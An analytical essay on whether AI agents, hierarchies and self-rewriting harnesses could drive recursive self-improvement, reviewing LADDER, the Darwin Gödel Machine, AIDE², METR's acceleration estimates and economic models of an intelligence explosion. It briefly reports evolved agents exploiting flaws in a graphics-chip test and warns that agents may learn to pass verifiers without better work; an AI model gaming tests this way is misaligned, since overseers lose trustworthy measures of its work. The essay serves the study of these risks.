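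The verifier also limited the harm from badly chosen practice problems. One of the paper's examples starts with the integral of (*x*² + 1)/(*x*⁴ + 2*x*² + 1), which simplifies to the standard integral of 1/(*x*² + 1). The supposedly easier version, *x*²/(*x*⁴ + 1), takes far more work to integrate. About 8% of the generated problems were practically unsolvable. These wasted computation but taught the model nothing false, because the model earned no reward on them.

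The gains levelled off after about 250 training steps. The model still had trouble with integrals that need a combination of techniques or an unfamiliar substitution. By practising easier problems, it evidently learned the individual techniques better than how to combine them.

Delegation contributed nothing to this result. The easier problems are variants of the original rather than parts of it, and no agent combines their answers to solve it. The method therefore doesn't require the hard problem to be divisible, which is an advantage over amplification, but it does need a verifier.

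In a second experiment, LADDER raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the qualifying exam for MIT's annual Integration Bee from 50% to 73%. Simonds and Yoshiyama then trained the model further on about 800 variants of each question it had failed, and the score rose to 90%. That last gain was temporary because they restored the earlier version of the model after every question.

However, the extra training provides some evidence about recursion, based on three or four questions from a 20-question exam. When the original 7-billion-parameter model received the same extra training, it couldn't solve any of the questions that the LADDER-trained model had solved this way. The first round of training apparently made the model better at learning from the second.

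### Distilling a hierarchy, and repeating the process

SearchSwarm, the web-research system, is a more recent example of distilling a hierarchy. After training on successful runs of a lead agent with subagents, its small model did better even when working alone, so part of the benefit became permanent. But the untrained model never delegated, so the successful runs probably came from another model. Some of the gain may therefore come from that model's ability rather than from the hierarchy.

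Gandhi and colleagues' recursive agents also kept what they learned, including from subtasks that served as easier practice. But their model learned to work inside a hierarchy and still needs one to solve the hard recipes.

There is little evidence about many rounds of training. R-Zero is a system in which a model learns from problems it sets itself. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, a post on the Chinese technology blog 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), the answers that the model produced for its own training got worse. A wrong answer in the training data teaches the next version the same mistake, so repeated rounds without an outside check can make a model worse. LADDER's numerical verifier prevented this, but most research problems have no comparable check.

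Training can also make an agent better at improving its own work. In *AREX-2*, Liu (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on long records of solutions being refined, from machine-learning and programming tasks. The agent kept improving its solutions when given more rounds, and it also did well at web research, scoring 84% on BrowseComp. However, the rounds improve only the solution, and the agent starts the next task unchanged.

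### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A harness is ordinary code, so a programming agent can edit its own. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change is beneficial. Current systems can't produce such proofs, so they make a change and test whether it helps. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an early agent of this kind.

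*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple programming agent that has a command line and a file editor. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker versions stay in the archive because they may lead to something better. Two of the best agent's ancestors did worse than their own parents.

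Three systems from 2026 build on the same idea but differ in what the agents may change.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on people for one step, the procedure that turns records of failures into instructions. Their system has a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself.

In Weco AI's AIDE², one research agent rewrites another. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an outer loop that proposes new code for the agent, runs the new version on a set of research tasks, and keeps the change only if the score on hidden data rises. *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) has a similar outer loop that writes new search methods for an inner loop.

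*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) improves the evaluators, such as code reviewers, alongside the agents. It does this because the search for better agents stalls once most of them do well on a fixed test and their scores no longer show which is best. One evaluator scores the agents for a set period. A challenger then replaces it only if it does better on trusted examples, such as human-graded proofs, and the system deletes the old evaluator's scores.

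| System | What could change | What stayed fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A programming agent's tools, prompts and workflow | The model, the tests, the choice of which agent to modify, and the procedure for turning failures into instructions |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | The model, the tasks, the scoring and the choice of which agent to modify |
| AIDE² | A research agent's code, including its search method and memory | The models, the budget per task, the scoring and the agent that wrote the changes |
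| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agents, including the meta agent, and their evaluators | The models, the scoring program and the trusted examples |

### Gains on new tasks, and comparisons with human tuning

The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50% over 80 iterations. Scores on tasks used in the search are usually too high, because the search keeps agents that happened to do well on them. On Polyglot, another programming benchmark, the best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% of the whole benchmark. The starting agent solved 14% of each.

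Much of the gain carried over to new conditions. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice as much as the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the underlying model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the improved one solved 59.5%. Improvements to a harness can therefore remain useful after the underlying model is replaced.

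The best Darwin Gödel Machine agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent that SWE-bench's organisers had checked, but worse than the best commercial agents. The initial agent was deliberately simple, so some of the 30-point gain came from adding features that human engineers had already invented.

This applies even more to Hyperagents. The starting agent scored zero at predicting whether conferences would accept papers, because it gave its answers in the wrong format. The improved agent scored 71% on new papers, compared with 63% for a human-designed reviewer. In a harder test, the system started with a good human-built program for grading mathematical proofs and raised its accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

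AIDE² has the best-controlled gains, because every version of the agent had the same dollar budget for each task and so couldn't score higher just by using more tokens. In eight days, the system tried 99 changes and accepted seven, raising the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four changes.

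On four other benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat the human-developed one. One of these involved improving a weather-forecasting model, a subject absent from the search. The rate at which the discovered agents exploited flaws in a test on programs for graphics chips also fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's product.

The eight days of automatic search relied on the two years of human work, so the result does not show that search can replace that work. The search began with a simplified version of an agent that people had designed, and Weco's finished product, an agent running on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the changes.

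The Red Queen system's most impressive result is on DeepSWE, the benchmark of long programming tasks. All scores here are for GPT-6 Astra:

| Agent | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary harness | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Evolved with a fixed evaluator | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
| Evolved with improving evaluators | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the evolved harness improved the score by 13 points, but raising the effort in the ordinary harness improved it by 14. At high effort, the evolved harness added less than three points. The evolved agents' scores are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests the test had 28 tasks or a small multiple of that. If there were 28, the lead over the fixed evaluator at low effort was only two tasks.

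Results are weaker where no program can check the answer. Four AI reviewers accepted an average of 38.8% of the evolved writer's scientific papers, compared with 21.8% for a writer evolved at a similar cost with fixed evaluators. But no human judged the papers, and one of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself. The human-designed reviewer accepted only 2%, up from 1%. On Olympiad proofs, a human-designed prover earned full marks on 55% of attempts, compared with 48.3% for the evolved prover.

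### Did delegation do any of the work?

These searches could have discovered hierarchies, since an agent that can edit its own code can add subagents, but most of the reported changes are of other kinds. The Darwin Gödel Machine added more precise file editing, several attempts at each task and a second model call to choose the best attempt. AIDE² found a new search method and ways to compress the agent's growing history. The meta agents in Hyperagents started keeping records of past scores and notes on what had worked.

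A single agent can use all of these. Better memory and compressed histories also provide some of the benefit of fresh contexts. A hierarchy should have to beat the baseline of making several attempts and using a selector to choose among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's extra attempts also use more computation per task, so part of its gain may come from that computation.

Hierarchies could still be useful for self-improvement. Most of the test tasks were short, and delegation rarely helps on short tasks. All four searches also left the model unchanged, whereas the largest gains from delegation came from training a model to delegate. A search on month-long projects with a model trained to lead might produce different results.

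Division of labour helped the search in the Red Queen system. The reviewer's grades for the programming agent's work influence which versions survive, but the finished programming agent works without the reviewer. The two roles also shared most of their improvements. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of accepted code changes affected parts that both roles used.

Pairing a strong lead with cheap workers saved money here, as it did in ordinary hierarchies. In an account of the project for general readers, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues report using GPT-5.5 to propose changes and the cheaper Nemotron 3 Ultra to review papers. Performance stayed close to that achieved by using GPT-5.5 for both, at a thirteenth of the search cost. They have not yet tested this on programming or proofs.

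### Combining the two routes

A better harness can produce better training data, and a better model may be able to use changes to the harness that its predecessor couldn't. *ScienceBuddy* (Yang, 2026) describes a scientific assistant built on this idea. An inner loop improves the harness while the model stays fixed, and an outer loop then trains the model inside the improved harness. A hierarchy would fit this scheme well, because its agents could first find a better way to divide their work, then train on the results, and start the next round with a model that no longer needs help with the easier parts.

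Agents can also improve the training process directly. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an online commentary, describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent changes the code that trains a small language model and keeps the change if the model's predictions improve. After about 700 experiments, the agent had found about 20 useful changes, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2's quality from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Faster training benefits every later model trained with the same code. But this loop, too, needed only one agent and a reliable measure of success.

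### Does getting better at a task make an agent better at improving itself?

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself, because rewriting an agent's code is a programming task. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having the original agent write every change while the rest of the system stayed the same. Progress was good at first but soon tapered off, whereas the full system kept improving. This suggests the improved agents were also better at making improvements.

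However, the scores that earlier systems used to choose agents only weakly predict how much those agents' descendants eventually improve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. A mediocre agent's descendants may do much better than those of a high-scoring agent. Judging an agent by the average success of its whole line of descendants raised the correlations to 0.63 and 0.78. The Red Queen system chooses agents this way.

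Hyperagents provides the most direct measurement. Zhang and colleagues had agents that had evolved on paper reviewing and robot control build a task agent for an unfamiliar job, grading Olympiad mathematics. The meta agent had 50 attempts to improve the task agent but couldn't change itself. All the task agents started with a score of about zero.

| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain after 50 attempts |
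| --- | --- |
| Neither agent | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved meta agent, so the system had learned something general about how to improve an agent, though it may have been fairly basic. The original task agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. The evolved meta agents came from runs that had already dealt with the same problem in paper reviewing, which may have given them a large advantage. The final score was also slightly below the human-built grader's 0.67.

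The advantage also shrank with time. When the whole system kept evolving for 200 iterations, the version with a head start reached 0.64 and the version without one reached 0.61. That difference could be due to chance, whereas the gap should have grown if improvements compounded. The test may have been too easy to show compounding, since both versions ended up close to the human-built grader and further gains may be hard for any system.

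AIDE² shows even less compounding, because the same human-developed agent, not the improved one, wrote every change during the eight-day run. Each accepted change became the starting point for the next, but the seven changes came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of acceleration. Srikanth and colleagues later had one of the discovered agents write the changes. It also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to show whether it was better at this than Weco's own agent, and further runs were too expensive.

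The Red Queen study did not separately measure the ability to improve, though its search kept making progress after the version with a fixed evaluator had stopped. The runs were short, and the trusted examples that keep the evaluators reliable also limit what they can learn to recognise. The University of Cambridge's July 2026 announcement, *The Red Queen hypothesis*, also called the work preliminary. Wen's 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

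## What results would count for or against recursive self-improvement?

For hierarchies to drive recursive self-improvement, five claims all have to be true:

1. A hierarchy solves tasks that its members can't solve alone on the same budget.
2. The gain lasts, so the next generation of agents starts from a higher level.
3. The improved agents form a better hierarchy, which solves tasks that are harder still.
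4. All of this holds for the work of improving AI, and not only for puzzles or web research.
5. The gains do not shrink away from round to round.

Each of the five claims needs its own evidence. For example, a better agent may no longer need help with the work it used to delegate, so its hierarchy would add little unless there were harder tasks that could still be divided well. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all five being true would be about 33%.

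| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would undermine it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The hierarchy does more than its members | It solves tasks that a single agent fails in every one of many attempts, at the same total cost. | A single agent catches up by summarising its history or by retrying with the same verifier. |
| The gain lasts | After training, one agent solves new tasks of a kind that used to need the hierarchy. | The model improves only on the kinds of task it practised, or learns just as much from a single agent's answers. |
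| Better members make a better hierarchy | The new hierarchy leads its own members by as much as the old one did, on harder tasks. | The lead vanishes as the members improve, even on tasks that leave plenty of room. |
| It works for AI research | Agents that divide the work themselves find training methods that also improve larger models. | The gains stop where quick automatic checks stop, or people still have to supply the plan. |
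| The gains do not shrink away | Over four or more rounds, the gain per dollar holds steady or rises. | Each round adds less than the last, or costs so much more that progress slows. |

Even if the first claim is false, recursive self-improvement could still happen by another route. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a feedback loop that doesn't depend on hierarchies. More capable AI adds research labour, and the increase in total research effort produces still more capable AI. A hierarchy that only worked faster could strengthen this loop by producing the next model sooner.

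### The arithmetic of rounds

Imagine an open-ended scale of difficulty on which every 10 points doubles the length of task a system can complete. The first round of improvement adds 10 points, and each later round adds *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

10 × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*)

If *r* is ½, the rounds add 10 points, then 5, then 2.5 and so on. The total approaches 20, so the system will never complete tasks more than four times as long as it could at the start. If *r* is 0.9, the limit is 100 points, or tasks about a thousand times as long. If every round adds at least as much as the last, there is no limit.

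Gains can therefore shrink every round and still add up to a large total, or even to one that grows without limit. If the rounds add 10, 10/2, 10/3, 10/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any number, but it takes 12,367 rounds to pass 100.

The first few rounds are weak evidence of which case applies. After three rounds, a system with *r* = 0.9 has gained 27 points and one with steady gains has gained 30. After ten rounds, the totals are 65 and 100.

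The scale has to be open-ended because gains on a benchmark capped at 100% must eventually shrink. The choice of scale also affects whether gains count as shrinking. A system that gains a steady 10 points per round on this scale doubles its task length each round, which would look like rapid acceleration if task length were measured in hours. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before they see the results.

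### When each round costs more

The verdict also depends on what the rounds cost. In these examples, the first round adds 10 points and costs $1 million.

| Gain, compared with the last round | Cost, compared with the last round | Total gain after ten rounds | Total cost | Points per $1 million in the tenth round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | Same | 20 | $10 million | 0.02 |
| Same | Same | 100 | $10 million | 10 |
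| Same | Double | 100 | $1,023 million | 0.02 |
| 20% more | Double | 260 | $1,023 million | 0.1 |
| Same | Half | 100 | $2 million | 5,120 |

On a fixed annual budget, progress speeds up only if the gains from each round grow faster than the costs. If gains grow by 20% each round but costs double, the total gain has no limit, but a dollar spent in the tenth round yields only a hundredth of the gain it yielded in the first. Each round would also take twice as long as the last, so progress would slow. A developer could keep the rounds on schedule by doubling the budget every time, but progress would then depend on the extra money.

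The last row describes an explosion. If the cost halves each round, the total stays below $2 million, however many rounds there are. If the time per round also halved, any number of rounds would take less than twice as long as the first. Real rounds can't keep shrinking forever, because training a model takes some minimum time and computation, but even a few such rounds would be dramatic.

### A decisive experiment

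An experiment on all five claims would start with tasks of increasing difficulty, from those a single agent nearly always solves to those no current system can solve. Many of the tasks should come from AI research, such as training a small model to a given standard with less computation. Each round would use new tasks, and some kinds of task would appear only in the tests, to detect systems that had only learned the practice material.

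Each round would have four steps:

1. A hierarchy and a single agent attempt the same practice tasks on the same total budget. The single agent can spend its share on longer work or on repeated attempts.
2. A verifier picks out the correct answers from each.
3. One copy of the model trains on the hierarchy's answers. Another copy, the control, trains on the single agent's answers, with the same amount of computation.
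4. The experimenters test both copies on the held-out tasks, alone and as members of a hierarchy. The first copy then goes into the next round's hierarchy, and the control becomes the next single agent.

The control is essential because a model can learn a lot from its own verified successes. LADDER's large gains in mathematics, for example, involved no delegation. If the control improves as much as the hierarchy, the gain comes from the training rather than from delegation.

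The verifier has to stay the same throughout, and the agents must not be able to read or change it. If it became more lenient, scores would rise without any improvement in the work. Even a fixed verifier can accept bad work. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of informal research updates, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. People should therefore inspect a random sample of accepted answers after every round. If the share of bad answers grew, the agents would be getting better at passing the verifier's checks rather than at the tasks.

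The experimenters should also say in advance what would count as failure. Reasonable criteria might be:

- On levels where the single agent solves 5% of the tasks, the hierarchy solves fewer than 20%.
- After training, an agent working alone keeps less than half of the hierarchy's gain.
- The control does as well in a hierarchy as the copy that trained on the hierarchy's answers.
- The AI research tasks show no gain, whatever happens on the others.
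- By the fourth round, the gain per dollar is less than half of what it was in the first.

By the usual statistical standards, telling 5% from 20% takes about 75 tasks per level for each system. Telling whether the gains are shrinking is much harder, because each gain is a difference between two scores, so the change from one gain to the next depends on three scores. If each score has an independent standard error of one point, the change has a standard error of about 2.4 points, which is barely small enough to detect a fall in gains from 10 points to 5. Today's test suites could not detect such a change, since on the same scale METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is 36 points wide.

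Running the experiment with both a weaker and a stronger model would show whether the gains last longer in the stronger one. The existing studies of distillation and self-rewriting agents cover parts of this design, but none combines several rounds, matched budgets and a single-agent control.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

The AI companies provide indirect evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

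METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

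METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate with AI and would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the evaluators are confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. But outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

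A plausible rival explanation is that Anthropic's jump in late 2025 may be a one-off benefit of large-scale training in reasoning, which OpenAI saw earlier. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's running series of comments, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced this training. Nobody credits that jump to AI assistance, since the agents of the time were too weak, and Anthropic's jump looks similar. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models.

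A new training method should move a company from one steady rate of progress to a faster one, whereas a feedback loop should make the rate keep rising. As far as nostalgebraist can tell from sparse data, progress at both companies was roughly steady before and after the jump. METR also thinks factors other than AI played a part in late 2025, so both explanations could be partly right, with AI's share growing during 2026.

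Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, looks at companies' records of real work and finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete inside the company grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. In contrast, the reviewers in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) think it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July, though they agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

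None of these figures separates the effect of hierarchies from that of single agents, because a researcher with one good programming assistant and a researcher with a hundred organised agents both count as AI speeding up research.

### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. A model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict text. Researchers measure its success by the loss, or log-perplexity:

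*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *p*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all *N* tokens of a text the model has not seen. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the loss is in natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. The ratio depends on how the trend is fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a range from four to ten.

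AI that improves the training of AI would produce a curve like this, but so would several other things.

OpenAI may simply have repaired its pretraining. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it already had but had lacked a working method to use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits this account, since any recovery after a long stall looks steep.

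Better data may also have contributed. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of old and new data and methods. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI could have helped to prepare OpenAI's data, but people could also have done this work.

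Part of the curve could be due to measurement error. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, which can affect the loss. The company also says the sample of unseen code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

Timing favours gw's explanation of the break itself. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that OpenAI's heaviest AI users went from about $1,000 of agent work a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of research work in February and more than 26% in August. Most of the growth in AI's contribution therefore came after the loss began to fall faster. That growth could still explain why the loss kept falling, and the next year's results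 should help to show whether it does. The fall should slow once the backlog is gone if OpenAI was using one up, but it should continue or steepen without a matching rise in computing power if AI is speeding up its own development.

According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed trend when the loss did. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so a benchmark score can rise while the loss stays flat. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning.

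Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had never stalled. This is roughly what we would expect if AI assistance sped up progress modestly at both companies and OpenAI also had a problem to fix. Such a speed-up would support the claim that AI can help to improve AI, but it would not show whether organising the agents mattered.

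### Patel and Erdil

Patel used to think that superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, perhaps within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Mathematics was the main reason for the change. AI went from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the Millennium problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model. Current AI is good at work like trying thousands of plausible recipes and borrowing ideas from neighbouring fields.

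This argument works only if AI research has reliable measures of success. One critic, Cindy Wu, wrote that finding measures that AI can't game is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that the loss on unseen text is one such measure, and suggests others, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He also argues that good learning methods tend to be general. For example, researchers built the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to beat existing translation systems, and it also worked for images.

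In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, traces their disagreement to the idea of a software-only singularity, in which AI learns to use a fixed supply of computing power and real data so much better that ten years of progress might fit into six months. This would require the feedback to continue through many factors of ten before it fizzles out. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too thin and puts the chance at 10–20% over the same period. His median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

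Patel's evidence from mathematics is strong evidence that AI can do difficult, well-defined research. It is weaker evidence that each improvement leads to another of similar size, which is Erdil's main doubt. Mathematics is also a poor guide to how much computing AI research needs, because checking a proof takes little, while testing a new training method may require training a large model. Patel's cleanest measure, the loss, misses most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3. Erdil's position is limited too, because so few rounds of improvement have taken place that a lack of evidence for a long feedback loop is only weak evidence against one.

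### More researchers or more computing power?

A company that automates research can run a million copies of its best researcher, but they may not do a million times as much, because some will repeat each other's work and others will have to wait for results. Economists often assume that *N* researchers make progress *N*^λ times as fast as one, where λ is between 0 and 1. If λ is ½, a hundred copies make progress ten times as fast as one.

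This penalty can decide whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability also doubles research labour, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the one before because the easy discoveries are gone. If λ is 1, each doubling takes 1.5/2 = 75% as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If λ is ½, twice the labour is only 1.41 times as effective, so each doubling takes 1.5/1.41 = 106% as long and progress slows down.

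Hierarchies could matter a great deal for recursive self-improvement, even if they never solve a task that a single agent couldn't. A lead agent that prevents duplicated experiments and passes on useful results raises λ. In this example, a modest increase that takes λ above about 0.58 is enough to turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. Results from large teams such as Agensh's, where each doubling of the team added little, are not encouraging so far.

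Computing power may be the tighter limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes it as the best objection to the idea that AI could improve itself faster and faster without more hardware. AI researchers need experiments, and the chips that run the researchers can't run experiments at the same time. A standard formula from economics expresses the problem:

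*R* = (½ *L*^ρ + ½ *K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*R* is the rate of progress, *L* is research labour and *K* is the computing power available for experiments, all set to 1 at today's level. ρ measures how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is −1, unlimited labour alone can only double the rate of progress. The limit is 4 times today's rate if ρ is −0.5, and 32 times if ρ is −0.2. At ρ = 0 there is no limit, and a hundred times as much labour makes progress ten times as fast.

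Nobody knows the right value of ρ. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration. But a roughly twofold speed-up is compatible with every value of ρ above −1, so bottlenecks could still appear later. Extra output already seems not to turn fully into extra progress. Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa of METR estimates from this that each researcher is more than twice as productive, which may be far less than an eightfold gain.

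The benefit of some discoveries also depends on the scale of training. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a new model design that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A company that can't enlarge its training runs would never get the larger benefit. Past progress may therefore overstate what AI could achieve on fixed hardware, because it came while computing power was growing quickly. Davidson thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and the size of their training runs changes little in that time.

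Davidson asks the companies to publish the data that would settle this. A company could test it more directly by holding its computing power for experiments fixed, increasing the number of AI researchers tenfold, and measuring how much faster its training methods improve.
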